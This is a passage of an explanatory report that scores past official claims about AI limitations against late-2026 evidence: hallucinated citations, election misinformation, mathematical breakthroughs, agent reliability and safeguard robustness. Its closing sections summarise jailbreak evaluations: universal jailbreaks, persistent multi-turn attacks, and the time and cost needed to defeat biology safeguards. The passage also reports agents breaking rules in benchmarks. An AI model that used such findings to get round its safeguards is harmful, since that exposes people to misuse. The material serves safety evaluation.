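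The number of cases depends on how many filings rely on AI, how often the model invents a citation, how often the lawyer fails to check, and how often somebody notices, so an eightfold increase doesn't mean that models invent citations eight times as often. If models invented citations half as often but 16 times as many filings relied on unchecked AI research, the count would still rise eightfold. Judges and opposing counsel have also learned to look for fake citations, which raises the count without any change in the models. Some lawyers may also be using free or outdated chatbots, in which case the count may not reflect how often the best current models invent citations.

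The count is a good measure of harm, though. A court with 1,598 such cases is worse off than one with 200, whatever happened to the rate. An official who saw only the benchmark results would have expected the problem to shrink. But the count can't settle whether the limitation persisted, because it can rise even when the rate falls. Settling that would require running the same citation test on leading models from 2024 and 2026, with a person or a program looking up every reference.

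### News and elections

News is difficult for a language model because the facts are newer than its training data, so the model depends on search. The UK government had listed "knowledge repositories" first among its remedies for hallucination, and search is the most common version of that idea.

It hasn't worked uniformly well. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests the ten leading chatbots with prompts about the news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that they repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. This is a rate, so growing use can't explain the increase. Chatbots with search may have found the false claims online and repeated them, and chatbots may also have become more willing to answer questions they would once have declined. The 2025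 figure predates every leading model of late 2026.

Chatbots' answers to election questions can be compared over a longer period. In early 2024, researchers put voters' questions to several chatbots, and Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of them wrong, according to Fortune (2024). The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from the autumn of 2025 and the following winter and found improvements, although under half directed voters to their state's official election site. CyberScoop describes follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026 in which both models' error rates had dropped to zero. But when asked who was running in current primaries for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. Although an incomplete list contains no false statement, it would mislead a voter about as much as one.

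The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest test, which came just before the midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026) reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers took questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions and put them to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two kinds of AI answer in Google Search. By late October, they had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

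Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on a stated fact. In 5.9%, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three on these questions, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

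The rate of clear factual errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained such an error, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the errors. If each service gave about the same number of answers, Claude and Copilot made a clear error in roughly 13% of theirs, and the other five services in fewer than 2%.

Anthropic disputed part of this, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results from the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

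Claude did poorly even though an Anthropic model is the most accurate of all on AA-Omniscience. That benchmark mainly tests recall, whereas a voter needs this year's deadline, and a model that has memorised a great deal may be more likely to give last year's. A search engine can also return an outdated page. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't change the incentive to guess, because a model that finds no clear answer still gains by inventing one under the usual scoring.

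Declining to answer also leaves voters without help. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

### The verdicts

| Part of the problem | Verdict | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing a fact | Narrowed | Hard questions missed: 44% in late 2025, 21% a year later |
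| Guessing instead of declining | Narrowed | Hallucination rate 91% for the most accurate model in late 2025; 57% for its successor and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in late 2026 |
| Inventing sources | Unscorable | Court cases rose from about 200 to 1,598, but the rate of invention is unknown |
| Misreporting a given text | Narrowed, with low confidence | Very low rates on short summaries, accurate copying from long texts |
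| **False statements, as worded** | **Narrowed** | False answers to hard questions: 40 per hundred in late 2025, 12 a year later |
| **Underlying problem** | **Narrowed** | Some services make few errors in use, others many |

The verdict on guessing was the hardest to decide. Argon's 4% rate is below the 5% needed for "overcome", and Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) says Google had opened Argon to paying customers by mid-October. But Argon scored nine points below Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general index, so it was hardly one of the most capable models, and Carbon was still restricted to selected users at the time. If we counted only the two highest-ranked models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, we would score guessing as "persisted", because their rates are well over half of Gemini 3 Pro's.

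For the claim as worded, the fall from 40 to 12 false answers gives an error-halving time of about seven months. This is probably too long, because the questions changed and Fable 5.2 would probably have done better on the older, easier set. But the measurement starts two years after the British paper, and most models were still wrong more often than right at that point. Progress from 2023 to 2025 was therefore probably much slower, so the seven-month figure probably doesn't hold for the whole period.

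The word "regularly" is still accurate, since a chatbot that gets one in ten answers about voting wrong is regularly wrong. "Narrowed" means only that models state falsehoods less often than they did. Bengio's other wording, that AI was not capable of "reliably avoiding false statements", is less accurate today, because Argon comes close to doing so on short factual questions by declining to answer when it doesn't know.

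The underlying problem is that people can't rely on a model's statement without checking it. This limitation would count as overcome if the most capable models combined Fable 5.2's knowledge with Argon's caution, and if tests using real questions, like the voting study, then found errors in no more than 5% of each major service's answers. It would count as persisted if the score depended on the typical chatbot instead of the best one. The typical chatbot matters because people who ask a chatbot when the polls close usually haven't compared hallucination rates first.

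## Scoring the claims about reasoning, mathematics and new ideas

In May 2024 Bengio described a general consensus that AI fell short of human-level reasoning, and named four specific limitations. Models might reach a right answer without identifying what caused what. The transformer design limited how many steps they could combine. They relied on memorised patterns, so they could fail on unfamiliar problems. They also seemed to have little ability to form new concepts. NSCAI and AI100 had said similar things about AI in general in 2021, so their scores rest largely on the same evidence.

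### Three digits by three digits

*Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested compositional reasoning with long multiplication, where each step is trivial and the only difficulty is in combining them. Multiplying 347 by 286, for example, means working out nine single-digit products, carrying some digits and adding three rows. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones.

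Occasional slips wouldn't produce such a steep fall. If GPT-4 had made independent mistakes at a steady rate, 59% success over nine products would mean it got each product right about 94% of the time. It would then have got all 16 products of a four-digit multiplication right 39% of the time. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching each problem with pieces of calculations from their training data instead of following the procedure. This works for small numbers because that data contains most of the pieces. GPT-3's results fitted this explanation, since after extra training on a huge number of multiplications it was nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones.

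Dziri and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that if every step carries some risk of error and later steps can't repair it, the chance of a right answer shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows. Agents face the same problem on long tasks, and they avoid it by finding and fixing their mistakes.

To produce each token, a transformer makes one pass through a fixed number of layers, and the calculations within each layer happen in parallel. A model with 100 layers therefore performs roughly 100 steps in a row, however many the problem needs. In another theoretical result, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under realistic limits on numerical precision, one pass can compute only what a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can. Most computer scientists believed that such circuits couldn't do some simple tasks, such as working out where a ball ends up after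 a long series of swaps among five cups. But these circuits can multiply, so the theory doesn't explain GPT-4's failures at arithmetic.

The limit also disappears once the model writes out its steps, as reasoning models do. Each new token brings another pass that can use earlier results, so a model that writes 1,000 intermediate tokens gets 1,000 passes in a row. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer with enough written steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Tools are another way round the limit. GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH when researchers let it write and run code and check its own answers.

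Bengio had said it was unclear how much the theory mattered in practice. It now seems to matter very little for models that write out their reasoning. These models still make mistakes when they combine many steps, as Claude Mythos 5 did on long chains of look-ups, but the theorem about a single pass isn't the reason.

### From exam questions to open problems

The MATH benchmark was useful for only a few months after the interim report. GPT-4 first scored 42.5% on it in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024, so the failure rate halved about every five months. Bengio and colleagues report that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems under competition-like conditions.

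All those problems had known answers. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed maths and science problems that need "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. That was out of date by May, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported ten more results on 1 August. In September one of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

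The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly judgements about AI and mathematics went out of date. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), we could calculate the expected number of primes up to n. The hypothesis states that the actual number differs from this by at most about √n, multiplied by a slowly growing factor. When n is one trillion, √n is one million, and there are nearly 38 billion primes up to n.

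In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but produced a smaller result on the same subject along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". By October AI had proved a weaker version. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 one week earlier.

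The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it in a day. They used a statement of the hypothesis, vetted by experts, that was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement. Several independent programs then checked the steps. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

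Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. A 20-by-20 grid has 20! such products, or about two quintillion, but a well-known shortcut gives its determinant in a few thousand steps. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

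The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n grid is at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. A shortcut like the determinant's would have a fixed exponent, such as n³. Here the exponent itself keeps growing with n, though slowly, so no fixed power of n is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker.

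An internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation keeps at least one line in place, which lets mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. The open question was whether something similar always holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, and the model constructed a transformation for which it doesn't. Mathematicians already had such examples for a broader class of spaces, so it was important to check that the computer-verified theorem was about Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that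 it was.

### How much people contributed

AI100 had written in 2021 that "independent" mathematical discoveries remained an open challenge, so the verdict depends partly on how much of the work humans did. For the Riemann hypothesis, they did a lot. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the model for months rather than simply asking it for a proof. Marcus thinks current AI couldn't have done it alone. According to Alpöge's own account, relayed in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he moved the search from a simpler setting to a more promising one, and Claude supplied an important idea near the end.

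People also did groundwork for the Navier–Stokes result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster announced progress with Alpöge only hours before OpenAI's announcement, and that this work built on a programme Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun.

Other results needed far less help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Quanta Magazine also contrasted these results with Alpöge's months of work. Marcus's argument is therefore good for the Riemann hypothesis but poor for AI mathematics in general.

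A harder problem for the scoring is that OpenAI produced the October results with an internal frontier model, while the verdicts are about models that the public can use. A less famous result involved a public model. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and computer scientists had wanted a method this fast that made no random choices for decades. Khanna and colleagues wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can pay to use, generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual input, and that they then verified and simplified the work.

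### Two hundred ordinary conjectures

Companies announce the problems their models solve, but a list of successes doesn't show how often a model fails. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) chose problems at random instead. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026, sampled 200 of the papers and took one conjecture from each.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, with the full paper and web search. If it failed, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro continued from its notes, and GPT-6 Astra Pro made the last attempt. The prompts contained no hints about the mathematics. A typical conjecture that went through all three rounds cost about three dollars.

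The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each one and accepted 84% of them, or about 105, just over half of the sample. No expert checked the results, and a copy of the solver may well miss the solver's mistakes. Jenne and colleagues warn readers not to treat the figures as rates of newly solved problems.

Many of the solutions were also less impressive than "open conjecture" suggests. In the first two rounds, the reviewing models rated about 60% of the accepted counterexamples as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would routinely try them, and the rest as standard constructions. Some exploited an oversight in the wording, such as a graph with a single point that one model labelled a "literal counterexample". Surprisingly many of the proofs were of conjectures that a later paper had already settled, though three of nine such proofs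 contained an independent argument. The six counterexamples from the final round were better, and the reviewer rated five of them as non-trivial modifications of known objects.

The study doesn't cast much doubt on the famous proofs. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely and worked on it for well over a century, so a careless omission in its statement can't explain the success. Jenne and colleagues spent a few dollars on public models and allowed one attempt per round, so stronger models with more time might do much better. But their results are a better guide than the famous proofs to what a mathematician gets from an ordinary request, which is quite often a solution, though usually a routine one.

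### Recall or reasoning

A model might solve a familiar-looking problem by remembering the answer, so researchers change details that don't affect the solution. The best-known such test of arithmetic is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the text mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Adding irrelevant details like this cut accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, the early version of o1.

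Bengio and colleagues still cited a significant drop in performance from irrelevant information in February 2026. Nobody seems to have published results on *GSM-Symbolic* for the leading models of late 2026, so the best recent evidence comes from tests that alter problems in other ways. When Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names in their planning tasks, GPT-4.1 no longer solved any of the tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. The weakness almost disappeared in that test within a year.

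New problems are a stricter check than altered ones. Jenne and colleagues describe the second batch of First Proof, ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had not published their proofs, so no model could have memorised them. Experts marked the answers of ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three other systems. At least seven questions received a passing answer from at least one system, and the argument differed from the mathematicians' own on three.

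The experts also found that some answers used other people's results without credit, badly enough to count as plagiarism in human work. This suggests that the models rely heavily on remembered methods, even when they can't remember the solution. Human mathematicians do the same, though they are supposed to cite their sources. The officials had complained that models failed when they couldn't remember a solution, but the models mostly didn't fail on these questions.

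Puzzles designed to make recall useless point the same way, since GPT-6 Astra's best score on the games of ARC-AGI-3 was nearly perfect.

### New proofs and new concepts

*Lista de usos y expectativas de la IA en matemáticas* (Alonso, 2026) lists settling open problems, introducing concepts and developing whole new theories as separate possible uses of AI in mathematics. Bengio's claim was about the last two.

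According to Aaronson, both proofs of VP ≠ VNP appear to combine a highly non-trivial way of compressing a calculation with diagonalisation, a method logicians have used since the nineteenth century. A difficult step isn't necessarily a new concept, so these proofs are weak evidence either way.

The clearest example of a new concept comes from OpenAI's October release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can find even slightly better approximations than the known ones. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper on the night it appeared. In messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she described its central device as a "completely new bizarre code" with a crazy recursive construction. She also called the paper horribly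 written and thought that a more natural proof might exist, so she had no obvious motive to exaggerate its originality.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight and that these proofs don't. The written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to extract its ideas. This is a serious complaint about the value of the result, but it has less bearing on whether the model had a new idea, because an idea can be new before anyone else understands it. OpenAI reported in August that the disproof of the Erdős conjecture had already inspired further work by others.

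New concepts were rare in the random sample, where 100 of the 125 proposed solutions introduced no definitions of their own. This is a crude measure, since many good human proofs don't need a new definition either, and Jenne and colleagues give no human figure for comparison.

### Common sense and causes

Researchers already had tests of common sense when NSCAI wrote in March 2021 that AI lacked it. In HellaSwag, a model reads a description of an everyday scene and picks which of four continuations makes sense. GPT-3 scored 79.3% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023, almost the same as people. The failure rate therefore halved about every 16 months. GPT-4 was further behind people on WinoGrande, where a model has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to. It scored 87.5%, compared with 94% for people.

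Models' common sense about physical space has improved less. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models often failed at basic tasks such as counting the objects in a scene. On the easy level of *MindTopo*, GPT-6 Astra still scored 18 points lower than people.

Causal reasoning is much harder to score. Suppose patients who take a drug die more often than those who don't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. *CLadder* (2023), a benchmark by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions of this kind. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, and 70% with a special prompt. Guessing would give about 50%.

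Bengio complained that a model might give the right answer without having identified the causes itself. Even a perfect score on *CLadder* wouldn't rule this out, because its questions state which things affect which, and the model only has to apply the rules of causal inference. The closest test of whether a model can identify causes in 2026 is probably ARC-AGI-3, since the player has to discover the rules. But the rules of a small game are far simpler than the causes of a disease, and nobody has a score for the models of May 2024 on a comparable test. The 2026 international report doesn't include causality in its list of things AI can't do, but this isn't evidence that models have overcome the limitation.

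### The OECD's forecast for 2026

Officials rarely attached dates to their expectations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, gave one in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). In 2021 it asked a panel of computer scientists which questions AI could answer in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests whether adults can use texts and numbers in everyday life. The experts judged that AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions, up from 55% in a similar exercise in 2016, and about two-thirds of the numeracy questions. They expected AI to answer essentially all of both by 2026.

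Those ratings were the experts' opinions, because nobody ran a model on the test. The experts disagreed more about numeracy than about literacy, so the two-thirds figure averages quite different views.

If "essentially all" means a failure rate of 5%, the forecast implied that failures would halve every 30 months in literacy and 22 months in numeracy. Failures on MATH, a harder test, halved every five months. The literacy forecast has almost certainly come true, since the questions ask for information from short texts. The numeracy forecast probably has too, but some of its questions depend on pictures and charts, which models still sometimes misread. No one seems to have published results for a late-2026 model on the full test, so neither forecast gets a formal verdict or counts toward the totals.

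### The verdicts

| Claim | As worded | Underlying problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense (High-Level Expert Group, NSCAI) | Overcome | Narrowed |
| Causality (AI100, Bengio) | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| Compositional reasoning (Bengio) | Persisted | Narrowed |
| Generalisation (NSCAI, AI100, UK government, Bengio) | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Mathematical discovery (AI100) | Overcome | Narrowed |
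| New ideas, "not capable" (Bengio) | Overcome | Unscorable |
| New ideas, "appears to be limited" (Bengio) | Persisted | Unscorable |
| Human-level reasoning (Bengio) | Persisted | Narrowed |

The claim about compositional reasoning is correct as worded but almost useless. Bengio wrote that the transformer had fundamental limitations "in principle", and because that rests on a theorem, it stays true however well models perform. In practice, models now combine thousands of steps, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about a third of large planning tasks, so the underlying problem remains.

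The verdict on generalisation uses the UK government's softer wording, an "uncertain ability to generalise", because the government wrote it about language models and it is the fairer test. Bengio's phrase, "unable to cope with novel scenarios", is now plainly false. The verdict would be "overcome" if a leading model did as well on altered problems as on the originals in several fields. AI100's sentence also mentions social norms, for which no agreed test exists.

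The score for mathematical discovery depends on how often a model can settle an open problem it is given. In 2021, models practically never could. If the reviewing models in the random sample were right, public models now fail slightly less than half the time, which only just meets the standard for "narrowed". Expert checking would probably lower the success rate, while longer attempts with newer models would raise it.

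Bengio's two versions of the claim about new ideas get opposite verdicts because one is hedged. One good example is enough to refute the unhedged version, "not capable", and the code in the Unique Games proof is such an example. The hedged version still holds for ordinary use as long as models mostly rearrange known constructions. Anyone who thinks the code merely recombines older codes would score both versions "persisted". A fair test of the underlying problem would have experts rate new concepts from models and from mathematicians without knowing the source of each.

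The lack of human-level reasoning persists as worded, because the claim requires only one kind of reasoning in which people are clearly better, and the spatial puzzles provide one. AI100's broader prediction, that AI would stay "very far" from human abilities without closer ties to the physical world, cannot be scored because no test measures the distance from all human abilities at once.

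## Scoring the claims about inconsistency and weak safeguards

In 2023 the UK government wrote that the phrasing of a question could significantly affect a model's answer, and in 2024 Bengio's interim report said that models do "not always" produce consistent text. Both also said that safeguards against harmful requests failed when people set out to defeat them. A model has to prove a theorem only once, but most work requires it to be reliable every time. For example, an airline's customer service agent has to treat two people with the same complaint in the same way, however they phrase it, and refuse anyone who is trying to trick it.

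### Running the same task five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers connected each model to tools and used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA sets tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The study used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

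Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero wherever the developer allowed it, but the results still varied. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A small rounding difference can change one token, and the model then continues from different text.

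*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If there are T tasks and the agent completes a given task in a share p of its runs, then

outcome consistency = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where the sum runs over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. If it succeeds in 80% of runs, 2p − 1 is 0.6, and the task scores 0.36.

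| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | almost 100% | 77% |
| 99% | 0.96 | almost 100% | 95% |

The last two columns show how an agent can look excellent in a demonstration but disappoint the people who use it every day. An agent with an 80% success rate will almost certainly complete the task at least once in five runs, but it will complete all five only about a third of the time.

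Outcome consistency doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. The first always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and scores 1 for consistency. The second has a 60% chance of completing each task and scores 0.04. A firm could give the first agent its 60 tasks and leave the other 40 to staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second.

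With only five runs, the formula also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so its average score is about 0.2 instead of 0. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the outcome-consistency calculation, so figures quoted from it may not match the current ones.

### What improved in 24 months

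Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures, which the study divides into four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | Trend in newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models near the ceiling on the first two; modest improvement on rewording |
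| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines them | Calibration noticeably better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Far fewer breaches, mostly of low or moderate severity |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only a little while accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

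Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it completes 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it completed than on those it failed. An agent that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

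To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They divided an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.9. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when only the wording of an instruction changed.

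This ratio can miss some of the problem. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, its accuracy doesn't change and it gets a perfect score. On the other hand, GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some tasks, so some failures may not be the agent's fault.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more from run to run because it has more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The changing order makes their work harder to audit, though it doesn't matter much to a customer who gets the right refund.

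### How much the small gains prove

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. They say this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Requiring perfect accuracy seems a little too strong, because a model with a 99% success rate on every task already has an outcome consistency of 0.96. Consistency should therefore follow if accuracy gets high enough.

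A bigger difficulty is that outcome consistency can fall while a model improves. When a model goes from never completing a task to completing it half of the time, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0. Accuracy rose during the study, so models presumably completed many tasks on some attempts but not others, and consistency could stay flat even as they steadily improved. The share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five would be a better guide for most users.

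The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold. A single τ-bench task accounts for almost 4% of the result, and a language model judged the rule breaches. Results may differ in other kinds of work. When METR tested GPT-5 on longer software tasks, the agent got the same result on every attempt at about two-thirds of them, which implies an outcome consistency of at least 0.67. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no longer the leading ones by December 2026, and nobody seems to have published the twelve measures for their successors.

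Bengio and colleagues were more positive in February 2026, writing that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, though no combination of methods gave the high reliability that critical uses require. Both statements can be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still make them unpredictably. The two documents aren't fully independent, since Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worked on both.

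### Why an adversary needs a different test

An ordinary user runs into a model's weaknesses by accident, so the average failure rate on typical requests is a good guide to what that user will experience. But a high average block rate is a poor reason to trust a safeguard against attackers, because they look for weaknesses and can try many times. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests and attempts are independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through, and after 500 tries the chance is above 99%.

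*Proprietary Problems*, a study by Cisco, which sells security products, compares single-attempt attacks with persistent ones on 15 models. Single attempts succeeded at nearly the same rate against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). When testers persisted over several turns of a conversation, the rates were 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models resisted persistent attacks better than single attempts, so one score can't simply be converted into the other.

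Evaluators usually test a safeguard by giving skilled people time or money and recording how much they need to get past it. This can prove that a safeguard is weak but not that it is strong, because a better team might have succeeded. Consistency is easier to establish because a large enough random sample of ordinary tasks is sufficient. Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks, so the improvement they found in safety isn't evidence about safeguards.

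### From ten minutes to seven hours

The official wording softened from describing safeguards that almost anyone could defeat in 2023 to a claim in 2026 that would be true even if only a few experts could defeat them. In October 2023 the UK government wrote that safeguards "are not robust" and that simple methods were often enough to get past them. (The table of claims omits this sentence because it is in the paper's chapter on risks.) In May 2024 Bengio's interim report said that safeguards "have not reliably prevented even overtly harmful" outputs. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers "still cannot fully prevent" overtly harmful actions, and that the success rate of attacks was falling but still relatively high.

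The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives figures for the effort needed to break safeguards. The institute's testers found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. An expert took ten minutes to defeat one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the same kind of safeguards on another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

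The report doesn't name the two models, and they may come from different companies, so the 40-fold increase doesn't establish a trend across all developers. Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours of effort, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who works at the institute, also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

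More capable models don't seem to be better protected against attacks. The UK AI Security Institute analysed data from a public attack competition and found that models' scores on a standard science benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute thinks the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into building and testing it.

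*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), a more recent comparison by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI's automated tools found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for under $300, and Grok 4.5 failed for $58 in every subject tested.

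FAR.AI's failure to defeat two of the models is consistent with the institute's perfect record. The institute used expert attackers, while FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it found that expertise increased the number of successful attacks on some models about tenfold. It describes its results as a minimum standard, not proof that a model is secure.

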